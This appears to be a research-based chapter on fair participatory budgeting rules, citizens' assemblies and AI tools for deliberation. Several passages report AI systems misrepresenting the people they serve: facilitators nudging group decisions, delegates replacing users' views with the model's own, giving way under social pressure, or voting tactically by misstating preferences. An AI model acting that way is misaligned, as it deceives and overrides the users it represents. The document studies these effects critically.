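In April 2023, Wieliczka in Poland became the first place to use the method, allocating 1 million zł to environmental projects. The 6,586 voters could choose as many of the 64 projects as they liked. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) counted the same ballots under both rules.

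| | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 23 | 30 |
| Voters with none of their projects funded | 28% | 18% |
| The same, among people who chose at least two | 15% | 9% |
| Average number of a voter's projects funded | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 6.1 km | 3.4 km |

Under the usual rule, the southern part of the municipality would have received nothing. A team that includes the method's developers produced these results, assuming that people would have proposed and voted for the same projects under either rule. The direction of the results is still convincing, because the method is designed to stop voters whose projects have already won from deciding all the others.

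It also lets officials explain exactly why a project lost. A nature trail costing 100,000 zł failed because its supporters had already spent part of their shares on more popular projects and had only 93,900 zł left. A resident can check that figure, which users of most systems in the earlier cases could not do.

About half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and for many of them it did not win. When Świecie adopted the method later that year, it required voters to choose at least three projects. *Świecie 2023* reports that 17 of the 22 projects won. The town also excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule removed one project that 14.7 percent of voters supported but would have used 48.2 percent of the budget.

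Aarau in Switzerland used the method to allocate 50,000 francs in June 2023. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that 17 projects won, whereas 7 would have won under the usual rule, and that a laboratory experiment had informed the city's choice of ballot and rule. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the winners came from every district, whereas the usual rule would have funded only city-wide projects and ones in the central district.

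*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that voters preferred the method and found it fairer, even when their own projects lost. This is limited evidence of legitimacy because only 808 of the 1,703 voters answered the survey after the vote, and they may have been more interested in the process than the rest.

Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have also used Equal Shares, and in 2025 Pruszków became the first Polish city to adopt it for its whole participatory budget of about 2.2 million zł. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* finds that Equal Shares often drops one of the four most popular projects that the usual rule would have funded. This is an argument against the method, although the University of Warsaw says such arguments are practically impossible to find. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical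 Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, compared the rules on 35 elections and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness but produced slightly less total satisfaction.

The university also calls the method resistant to manipulation, but Pournaras accepts that fairer voting methods can be manipulated too. For example, a voter who is sure the park will win could leave it off the ballot and save their share for the street lights. If too many voters did this, the park would lose.

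For many elections, the website of Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data, shows which projects Equal Shares would have funded instead of the official winners. As of August 2026, the library held almost 8.5 million vote records from 30 places.

### Who proposes and votes, and what survives screening

A fair counting rule helps only people who vote, and only if a project they want is on the ballot. In Aarau, 12 percent of the 14,310 eligible people voted, although the city had let immigrants and teenagers take part. Turnout has fallen in some larger cities. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) lists 95,899 voters for Warsaw's city-wide projects in 2021 and 75,255 in 2024. In Toulouse, however, the number rose from 4,532 in 2022 to 7,260 in 2024.

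*Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (2023) found more interest among people with higher socioeconomic status and among those who thought their neighbourhood was already in good condition. But participatory budgeting appealed more to younger people than to older ones, and more to Latine and Black respondents than to white ones, so interest only partly followed the usual pattern of political participation. The study suggests that unequal interest may not change outcomes much.

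Age patterns can differ between voting and proposing. The City of Helsinki's *Young people voted most actively in OmaStadi* reports that children of comprehensive-school age were the most active voters in all three rounds, and that 29 percent of them voted in the third. The City of Sacramento's *Idea Collection Demographics* gives a median age of 52 for the 508 people who took part in collecting ideas. Two cities are too few to prove a general gap, but voting takes much less time and confidence than writing a proposal.

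The share of proposals that reach the ballot varies widely between cities. In the Polish city of Gdynia, residents submitted 311 district projects for the 2025 budget, of which 232 reached the ballot and 77 won. The City of Gdynia's *Ewaluacja Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2025* shows that between 75 and 82 percent have reached the ballot each year since 2019. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a months-long process cut more than 1,300 proposals to 20, or about 1.5 percent. Nearby Somerville also puts 20 ideas to the vote. Volunteers score and select the ideas, according to the City of Somerville's *participatory budgeting voter demographics*.

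In Cambridge and Somerville, then, the people who screen proposals make most of the decisions. Zambrano and colleagues describe this stage as obscure and poorly documented in most places, with committees working without clear objectives. Counts of surviving projects cannot show whether proposals from poorer or less educated people are rejected more often. To find out, a city would have to record proposers' backgrounds and, ideally, the reason for each rejection, then compare rejection rates between groups.

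### Language models that shortlist projects

Zambrano and colleagues tested whether software could help screen projects by predicting which would be popular. They used six elections in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. Complete lists of submissions were not available, so they worked with projects that had already reached the ballot.

A language model asked to pick the best projects did about as well as chance. It did worse when given the previous election's winners, partly because it invented more projects. In a second approach, the model was given the results of similar projects from the previous election and estimated each project's votes. Mistral Large 3 reached a rank correlation of 0.39 in Toulouse and between 0.49 and 0.56 in Warsaw. A correlation of 0.39 means it ordered about 70 percent of project pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Conventional prediction programs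 did somewhat worse in both cities.

That accuracy is too low for strict screening. Even with project descriptions added, organizers in Toulouse would have had to keep at least the top 140 of 183 projects to retain every winner. Zambrano and colleagues therefore propose giving the predictions to human reviewers as one input and leaving the final choice to residents. They also argue that a documented algorithm could be more transparent than a committee with vague aims.

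A shortlist based on predicted votes can also exclude projects that a proportional rule would have funded. In the example town, a perfect prediction would rank the library last, so a shortlist of three would drop it and Equal Shares could not fund it. The problem gets worse if predictions come from past elections in which the same minority did not vote. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours the status quo and say shortlists should also consider representation and diversity.

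### Rules written by a language model

Thach and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, work on the rule instead. It wrote short programs that score projects, and the best ones served as examples for the next round. A program's grade was the total satisfaction it produced, with a large penalty if its fairness fell below a set level. The researchers used 617 real elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, 137 for developing the rules and 480 for testing them.

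The table gives average results for the 225 test elections with at least 1,000 voters and ballots on which people simply choose projects. Satisfaction is the money spent on a voter's chosen projects, as a percentage of the highest possible total. For groups that agree on projects they can afford, the fairness score measures how much of their entitlement the worst-served member gets.

| Rule | Total satisfaction | Fairness |
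|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total | 100% | 54% |
| Most votes first | 97% | 69% |
| Equal Shares with growing shares | 78% | 92% |
| The same, with leftover money going to the most popular projects | 80% | 93% |
| Rule written by the language model | 81% | 90% |

The model-written rule scores slightly higher on satisfaction than the best version of Equal Shares and slightly lower on fairness. The rules differ even less when satisfaction is measured by the number of projects instead of the money spent on them. The result is impressive for an automated search, but it gives a city little reason to choose the model-written rule over Equal Shares.

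There is also a good reason not to. One published rule scores each project by dividing the square root of its share of the voters by 1 plus its share of the budget. In the example town, the cycle path scores 0.580, the park 0.523, the street lights 0.516 and the library 0.510. The rule funds the first three and spends the entire budget in the north, as the usual rule does.

The formula uses only each project's cost and number of votes, so it cannot account for the fact that the same people voted for all three northern projects. The guarantee of Equal Shares applies in every election, whereas a high average fairness score over hundreds of elections does not protect a particular minority in the next one.

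Still, residents keep their votes under this design. The language model is used only before the election, and a council can read the formula, test it on old ballots and adopt or reject it. The council would be accountable for the formula just as it would be for one written by a mathematician.

### Guessing votes from text or from age and education

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, went further and tested whether a language model could choose projects without seeing any votes. They used 24 sets of ballots from paid online workers, each with about 75 voters and 10 or 20 projects. Three language models chose projects within a budget of $400,000 or $500,000, given the voters' preferences in one of three forms. The last column compares the satisfaction the models achieved with that of a simple program that looks for the most votes per dollar.

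| Information about preferences | Valid answers | Satisfaction compared with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 80% | 67% |
| Votes described in sentences | 75% | 70% |
| No votes, only age, sex and education | 72% | 68% |

Damle and Faltings conclude that language models can use natural language well and may do better with inferred preferences than with tables of votes. But removing the votes made little difference mainly because the models used them badly. In one case, a model received the votes but stopped after spending $137,000 of $500,000, while the simple program spent $481,400. The best single result, 90 percent, came from a model that received the votes as numbers.

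GPT-4o, not residents, wrote the sentences, basing them on the real ballots. Residents writing for themselves might describe one project at length and forget another they would have voted for. The experiment shows that a model can partly recover votes that another model has put into words, which is much easier than working out what people want from their own writing.

Damle and Faltings also tested whether the models could predict the popular projects without seeing any votes. Each model's predictions overlapped by 49 to 73 percent with the three quarters of projects that had received the most votes. If both lists contain three quarters of the projects, random guesses would overlap by 75 percent on average, so the models did no better than chance.

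Other researchers build a "digital twin" of each citizen, a model that predicts that person's choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on half of the participants predicted the choices of the other half from their age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

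The best model was right 77 percent of the time, and three others 69 or 70 percent. This was usually better than assuming that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right Bolsonaro's. All six models compared were more accurate for people with a college education than for those without, and for liberals than for conservatives and centrists. Reversing the order of the two options sometimes changed the prediction. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

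The word "twin" overstates what the basic version does, because two people who match on those five characteristics get identical predictions, even if one of them has a disabled child and cares most about ramps. Gudiño-Rosero also tested versions that used some of a person's own earlier choices, and these better reproduced the group's overall preferences.

Predictions were more useful for groups than for individuals. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for other participants raised this to about 75 percent. A city could use such estimates to notice that its voters' preferences differ from those of its residents, and then ask the people it had missed.

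*LLM Voting* (2024) compared 180 simulated voters with 180 people choosing among 24 participatory budgeting projects in Zurich. Zambrano and colleagues reviewed research of this kind and concluded that predictions for individual voters are poor but overall rankings are more reliable. They also reported that the order of projects on the ballot had an important effect.

### Where a prediction replaces consent

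When people vote, they tell the city what they want and authorize it to act on that. Even a perfect prediction of what they want would not give the city that authority. Zambrano and colleagues object that Damle and Faltings's approach could let a city run participatory budgeting without asking anyone to vote, which organizers and residents might find hard to accept as legitimate.

*Generative AI voting* (2024) examines language models that vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain. Pournaras argues that such voting will happen anyway and that proportional rules are a safeguard, because their results change less when the models are biased or inconsistent. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that anyone authorized the result.

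Equal Shares could even give the predictions most of the power. In Aarau, 12,607 eligible people did not vote. If a language model had voted for all of them, and each predicted ballot had counted as much as a real one, its ballots would have controlled 88 percent of the imaginary money. If the model's errors followed the Brazilian pattern, it would also misread people with less education most often.

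Consent would require at least that each person ask for the predicted ballot, see it before the deadline and be able to change it. Someone who requests and reviews a ballot has more or less voted. People who don't respond would still be absent, and the city would have to decide whether to treat their silence as agreement. Boston's parents also had not objected to the school district's four general goals until they saw their own school's new start time.

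### What a fixed vote can and cannot equalize

A ballot, like the paired choices in Pittsburgh, gives fluent speakers no extra say. In Aarau, a lawyer and someone who speaks little German each had 10 points, and neither could get more by explaining their preferences well.

A voting rule can achieve this without a limit on the ballot. Wieliczka let people choose any number of projects, and half chose one while some chose all 64. Under the usual rule, someone who chooses all 64 adds 64 votes to the count, but Equal Shares gives every voter the same amount of imaginary money, however many projects they choose.

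None of this helps someone whose idea never reached the ballot. A proposer has to know about the deadline, describe the project convincingly and often answer officials' questions about land or costs. A residents' association can share this work among its members, while a parent with two jobs may have only one evening for it. Voters then read the titles and descriptions, so good writing may also win votes, although the evidence is mixed. Adding descriptions improved Mistral's predictions in Toulouse, from 0.39 to 0.46, but worsened them in Wrocław, from 0.43 to 0.33.

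Automated shortlisting could increase the advantage. Once proposers learn that software screens their texts, those with the time and skill can imitate the wording of past winners. Zambrano and colleagues warn that this could happen and make projects less varied, but they did not test it.

Proportional rules can also select representative slates of free-text statements, but a city that votes on costed projects needs a fairer way to gather and screen proposals. It could send staff to neighbourhoods that submit few proposals to help people write them, and publish a reason for every rejection. Aarau explained the voting rule to proposers in advance, stressing that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. This gave people with low-cost ideas and small groups of supporters a reason to submit them.

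## Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

In Aarau, 88 percent of eligible residents did not vote on the city's participatory budget. A citizens' assembly does not depend on high turnout, because organizers choose a small group by lot, a method known as sortition, and try to make it resemble the population. The members spend days or weekends hearing experts, discussing a question and writing recommendations. Such a group could in principle decide what a public optimization system should aim for, because its members would have time to learn what the system's weights do.

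### Drawing a panel from volunteers

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. Organizers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly sent 30,000 invitations to build a pool of 1,500 volunteers, then chose 108 of them. Volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than other people, so a simple random draw from the pool would give an unbalanced panel.

Suppose half the people in a town have a degree. Organizers invite 10,000 residents, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 10. A simple draw would give each volunteer a 10 percent chance, but the panel would have eight graduates on average. A quota of five graduates and five non-graduates would match the town, but a graduate volunteer would have about a 6 percent chance of being chosen and a non-graduate 25 percent. Each group would get five seats for the 5,000 of its members who were invited,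 though the quota may seem unfair to the graduates who volunteered.

Quotas guarantee seats only for the groups they name. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that separate quotas for women and for young people can still leave out young women. A panel of five older women and five young men, for example, is half female and half young but has no young women. The selection methods in use at the time also did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of a seat.

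*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents lotteries that meet the quotas and make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. But equality can be measured in several ways. Suppose a panel of two needs one woman and one man, and one younger and one older person. The pool has one younger woman, one older woman, one older man and three younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, and the older woman only with one of the younger men, so there are four possible panels.

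| Lottery | Younger woman and older man, each | Older woman | Younger men, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible panel equally likely | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Squared differences in chances as small as possible | 40% | 60% | 20% |

No lottery can give all six people the same chance. The first lottery gives the people least likely to be chosen the highest chance possible, while the second brings the chances closer together overall but gives the younger men a lower chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the most random lottery that the quotas allow, which here is the first. Organizers would then have to justify only their quotas.

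Volunteers can also lie to improve their chance of selection. In the town example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise that chance from 6 to about 24 percent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) therefore treats resistance to manipulation as a goal alongside fairness and transparency.

### France's convention and the promise of no filter

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to propose ways to cut France's emissions by 40 percent from their 1990 level "in a spirit of social justice". In optimization terms, the government had already set a constraint, the 40 percent cut, and a vague goal, social justice, and the members worked out how to meet them.

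Organizers balanced the panel by gender, age, socio-economic background, education, region and type of area. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* gives the convention a score of 1 for representing women, 0.9 for young people and only 0.5 for the working class. The socio-economic quota evidently did not give working-class people their full share of seats.

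The members met for seven weekends and one online session between October 2019 and June 2020. They divided into five working groups. A legal committee helped translate their ideas into legal language, much as a language model translates a request into a reward function.

Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention produced 149 proposals, and the share that succeeded depends on who is counting:

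- In June 2020 Macron accepted 146, or 98 percent. The exceptions were a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.
- In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up 10 percent unchanged.
- Reporterre counted another 37 percent that the government had altered or weakened, which makes 47 percent if partial adoption counts.

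None of these figures is exactly the share of proposals that became law, because some proposals needed only a regulation or funding. The main law, the Climate and Resilience Act, passed in August 2021. The members had met in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and they rated its use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

A president cannot promise that parliament will pass a proposal, so "without filter" could only describe how proposals would reach the people deciding on them. But the government rewrote many of the proposals before parliament voted, which was a filter in the ordinary sense. An agency that asks an assembly to set an optimization system's goals could avoid this dispute by stating in advance who may change the result and when they must explain the changes.

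### Who gave the assembly its authority

Supporters argue that an assembly has a good claim to speak for the public because its members resemble the public and have studied the question. Members don't need donors or re-election, so they can recommend something unpopular. The usual example is Ireland, where assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and constitutional change followed on both.

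The main objection to citizens' assemblies is that voters can neither choose nor remove the members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to them. After hearing weeks of evidence, members may no longer think like the people they resemble, so a resident who disagrees with them has little reason to accept their view just because some of them share the resident's age and occupation. Organizers also have a lot of influence because they frame the question, write the timetable and choose most of the experts.

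The Irish case partly answers the first objection, because the assemblies only made recommendations and voters approved both changes in referendums. The referendums do less to answer the point about organizers, although voters could at least hear opposing campaigns before deciding. France held no referendum, and the assembly's members could not make the government keep its promise.

Most assemblies only advise. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that some assemblies are designed with the power to decide, and that others are permanent, such as the Citizens Council of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. An advisory role fits better with accountability in Bovens's sense. Members go home when the assembly ends, so a court or council can't easily question them about a plan that fails two years later, but it could still question an agency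 that adopted their advice.

### Who speaks once the panel meets

Even on a balanced panel, some members can have more influence on the discussion than others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calls for calm, reasoned argument favour people who already speak that way, and that listeners may discount what others say regardless of its merits. Sanders proposed making more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to frame it as an argument about the common good. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly argued that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling are legitimate parts of political discussion.

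One reply is that an assembly can accept all of these and still be deliberative. A member who describes missing three clinic appointments because of a bus timetable gives the others a reason to care about travel time. Defenders also point to small groups and trained facilitators, who can invite quiet members to speak. But this helps only with speaking time, and Sanders worried more about whose words the other members take seriously.

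The rules of a meeting affect who speaks and who has influence. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had groups of five discuss how to redistribute money. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke less than men and had less influence. When the group had to be unanimous, the gap disappeared even with few women. An assembly that wants to hear from a minority might therefore achieve more by changing its decision rule than by asking everyone to be considerate.

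Software can now do some of a facilitator's work. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberations in six middle-income countries on a Stanford University video platform that managed the queue of speakers and nudged people who had not volunteered to talk. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* reports encouraging results from Afghanistan.

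A larger experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide money between charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In the second of two studies, 675 people tried discussions with no facilitator, with a language model that summarized, and with one that asked questions and stepped in when it detected a problem.

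| | No facilitator | Summarizing | Asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women, in points | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". But the differences in how equally people participated were well within the margin of error, and people wrote slightly less with a facilitator than without one. The variance in messages is a crude measure, since someone can feel heard after one message that gets a thoughtful response, but it provides no evidence that quiet people spoke more.

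The facilitators also changed where the money went, although their instructions favoured no charity. Parisi and colleagues suggest that when a model repeats one person's unusual proposal, it can make the proposal look like a serious starting point for the whole group. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment tested five minutes of typing, not a weekend in a room with a trained facilitator. But if an assembly were choosing weights, a shift of five points could change a plan, and the members might still be pleased with the process.

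Facilitation may be better at getting people to share information. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 414 people started with different facts about three candidates. A model that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the facts in favour of the strongest candidate. In half of the groups it facilitated, at least two participants ended up aware of all of that candidate's outstanding qualities.

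### The Habermas Machine

A different approach is to keep the participants apart. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that collects written opinions and writes a statement for the group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

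1. Each person, usually in a group of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there are four winners.
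5. The participants rank these four themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The system writes revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The voting rule, devised by Markus Schulze, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, the rule in effect ignores the weakest majorities.

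The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, a member of each of 75 groups was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

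Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They also preferred it to a revision the machine produced without the critiques, so the critiques accounted for at least part of the improvement.

Groups also agreed more afterwards. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in a separate experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions.

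### Testing the weight of the minority

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine simply restated the majority's view. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the minority's opinions average 0 on this line and the majority's average 1, a statement at 0.7 gives the minority a weight of 0.3.

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques raised their weight somewhat above their share of the group.

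This is good evidence that the majority did not simply take over, but it is an average, so a particular minority could still have been ignored. The line is also a rough measure, since positions on it accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in how people rated their own stance. And although the statements moved towards the minority, people more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, compared with 20 to 26 percent for the minority.

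The team also ran a virtual assembly with a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert evidence that a normal assembly would hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts, but the shifts do not show that participants were better informed after three hours of meetings.

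### Objections to a single statement

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the voting rule. If three people in a group of five rank a statement first, it wins under Schulze's rule even if the other two hate it. The rule therefore does not guarantee the fair treatment of minorities observed in the experiments.

One proposal is the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block a statement if the share of statements that all its members prefer to it is larger than the share of people outside the group. At least one statement always survives. Suppose five people rank ten statements. Any two of them leave 60 percent of the people outside their group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer the same seven others to it. One person alone can block only their last choice.

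How much this protects a minority depends on the alternative statements, which a language model writes. If nine of the ten statements insult the same two people in slightly different ways, those two people cannot block all nine. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable, and they tested the idea only on preferences generated by ChatGPT.

Other critics reject the search for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the aggregation rule all contain judgements about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This reply is reasonable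 for a discussion, but it helps less if an agency needs a number by a deadline.

A statement can also win agreement by saying very little. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives sample answers to the question of whether we live in a golden age of democracy. One version of the Habermas Machine, built by prompting an ordinary language model, called the idea "complex and contentious", which nearly everyone can accept but is too vague to act on. The original machine gave a clearer answer, that democracy is in danger worldwide.

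Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that statements could become bland if the machine served very large groups. They suggest working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the result at each stage.

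Using several stages can also let a minority decide the result. If each stage followed a majority of six in ten, a position could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000, provided they were six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine blends views rather than just counting them, so the effect would probably be smaller, but the organizers who assign people to tables would have some power over the outcome.

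The same paper raises the problem that articulate groups may be better represented. The second model has to predict people's rankings from what they wrote, and it may do this less accurately for people who struggle to explain their views or write in non-standard English. Each person has one vote in the simulated election, but the machine may cast some of those votes wrongly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them. Participants' own rankings in step 5 already provide some protection, although by then the machine has discarded most of the candidates.

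### Five statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to produce a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people, so not everyone has to agree. The method applies proportionality from participatory budgeting to opinions in free text.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The system scores a statement by how much the least satisfied of its 20 strongest supporters likes it, and looks for the statement with the highest score. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

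This guarantees that if 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate 8 or higher. Just before the system first sets aside any of the 20, all of them are still available, so it could choose the statement they all rate at least 8. Whatever it chooses must therefore have 20 supporters who all rate it at least 8, and the person it sets aside is one of those supporters.

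The proof assumes that the language model finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on opinions about abortion policy. They drew five statements from the written views of 100 US residents, then matched 100 new participants to the statements, 20 to each. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement represented their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

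That is a strong result on a divisive topic. The guarantee is weakest for people who agree with nobody else, since the last 20 people are whoever is left over and may have little in common. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) developed the approach into a system called PROSE in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*.

A list of five statements describes a divided public more accurately than one vague sentence does. But a clinic can open in only one place, so a public body would still have to choose an aggregation rule to turn the list into a plan.

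### When people exaggerate

All these methods work best if people say what they really think. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains why averaging gives them a reason not to. Suppose five assembly members want the weight on children's health to be 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The average is 24. If the last member asks for 100 instead of 40, the average rises to 36, much closer to the 40 that member wanted.

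The median, or middle value, is 20 either way. A member who wants a higher weight cannot raise it by exaggerating, which makes the median a better rule for a single weight. It works less well for several weights that must add up to 100 percent. If three members each give 60 percent to a different goal and 20 percent to each of the others, all three medians are 20 and the total is only 60. Someone then has to scale the weights up, and members can influence one weight by misreporting another. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* places this problem in a family of impossibility results, so a better formula will not remove it completely.

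The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which leave less room for exaggeration than scores. But it takes written opinions at face value, and Tessler and colleagues say that people who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. Gudiño-Rosero found that strategically written texts can sway an AI-written consensus. Members of an assembly that meets face to face have some defence against this because they can ask one another what they mean.

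### Delegates that deliberate for people

An assembly takes a lot of its members' time, and some researchers want software to take part in their place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the statements of others. The site uses Schulze's rule to pick the winning statement. Users can correct anything their delegate has done.

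By the time of the report, 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that delegates wrote only from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the language model's view of a topic often replaced the user's. However, only 33 of the compared opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may be unusual.

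Users rarely caught such errors. Of 91 people whose delegate on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. The others may have made no changes because their delegate got it right or because they never opened the email, and the site has no way to distinguish these cases.

Low and colleagues also tested whether the winning statements were useful. They rated each statement on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). To measure how well a statement represented the delegates, they had two language models judge whether each delegate would prefer it to a plain summary of everyone's opinions. The table compares the site's own method with a single prompt asking a language model to write something specific.

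| | Preferred to the summary, GPT / Claude | Usefulness for policy, GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that statements become less representative as they become more specific. The GPT judge's ratings clearly support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative and about twice as useful. The tradeoff may therefore be smaller than it looks, and asking the users would be the obvious way to find out.

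Delegates can also be bad at holding a position. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that AI representatives gave way to larger numbers of opponents, longer arguments and more persuasive styles. Sanders and Young worried about the same pressures, so sending an AI delegate would not necessarily help a shy person.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full agreement much more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the closest comparisons, but their agreement did not indicate that their answers were right. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, while the agents almost always did.

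Delegates might also vote tactically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test that calculates the result of every ballot a model could cast, which shows whether the model misstated its preferences and whether doing so got it a better result. A user might welcome a delegate that votes tactically for them, but if every delegate did so, it would be hard to tell from the result what anyone wanted.

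### What an assembly could give an optimizer

An optimization system needs more exact recommendations than most assemblies produce. The table shows three forms a recommendation could take, using Ethiopia's health posts as an example.

| Form | Example | Left for others to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Put districts with the worst health first | How to measure health, and how much coverage to give up |
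| Limit | Reach at least 90 percent as many people as the best plan would | Which of the remaining plans to choose |
| Weight | Count each person in a district with poor health 1.5 times | Which districts qualify, and what counts as being reached |

Principles are the easiest thing to agree on, but also the easiest to reinterpret. The French members' experience with the government suggests that an assembly should do more than agree on principles.

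Limits are the most promising form of input for people without technical training. An assembly member can understand a limit such as "no village may be more than two hours from a clinic", and an auditor can check whether a plan complies. But several sensible limits may together rule out every plan, so the assembly would need someone to run the solver while it was still meeting.

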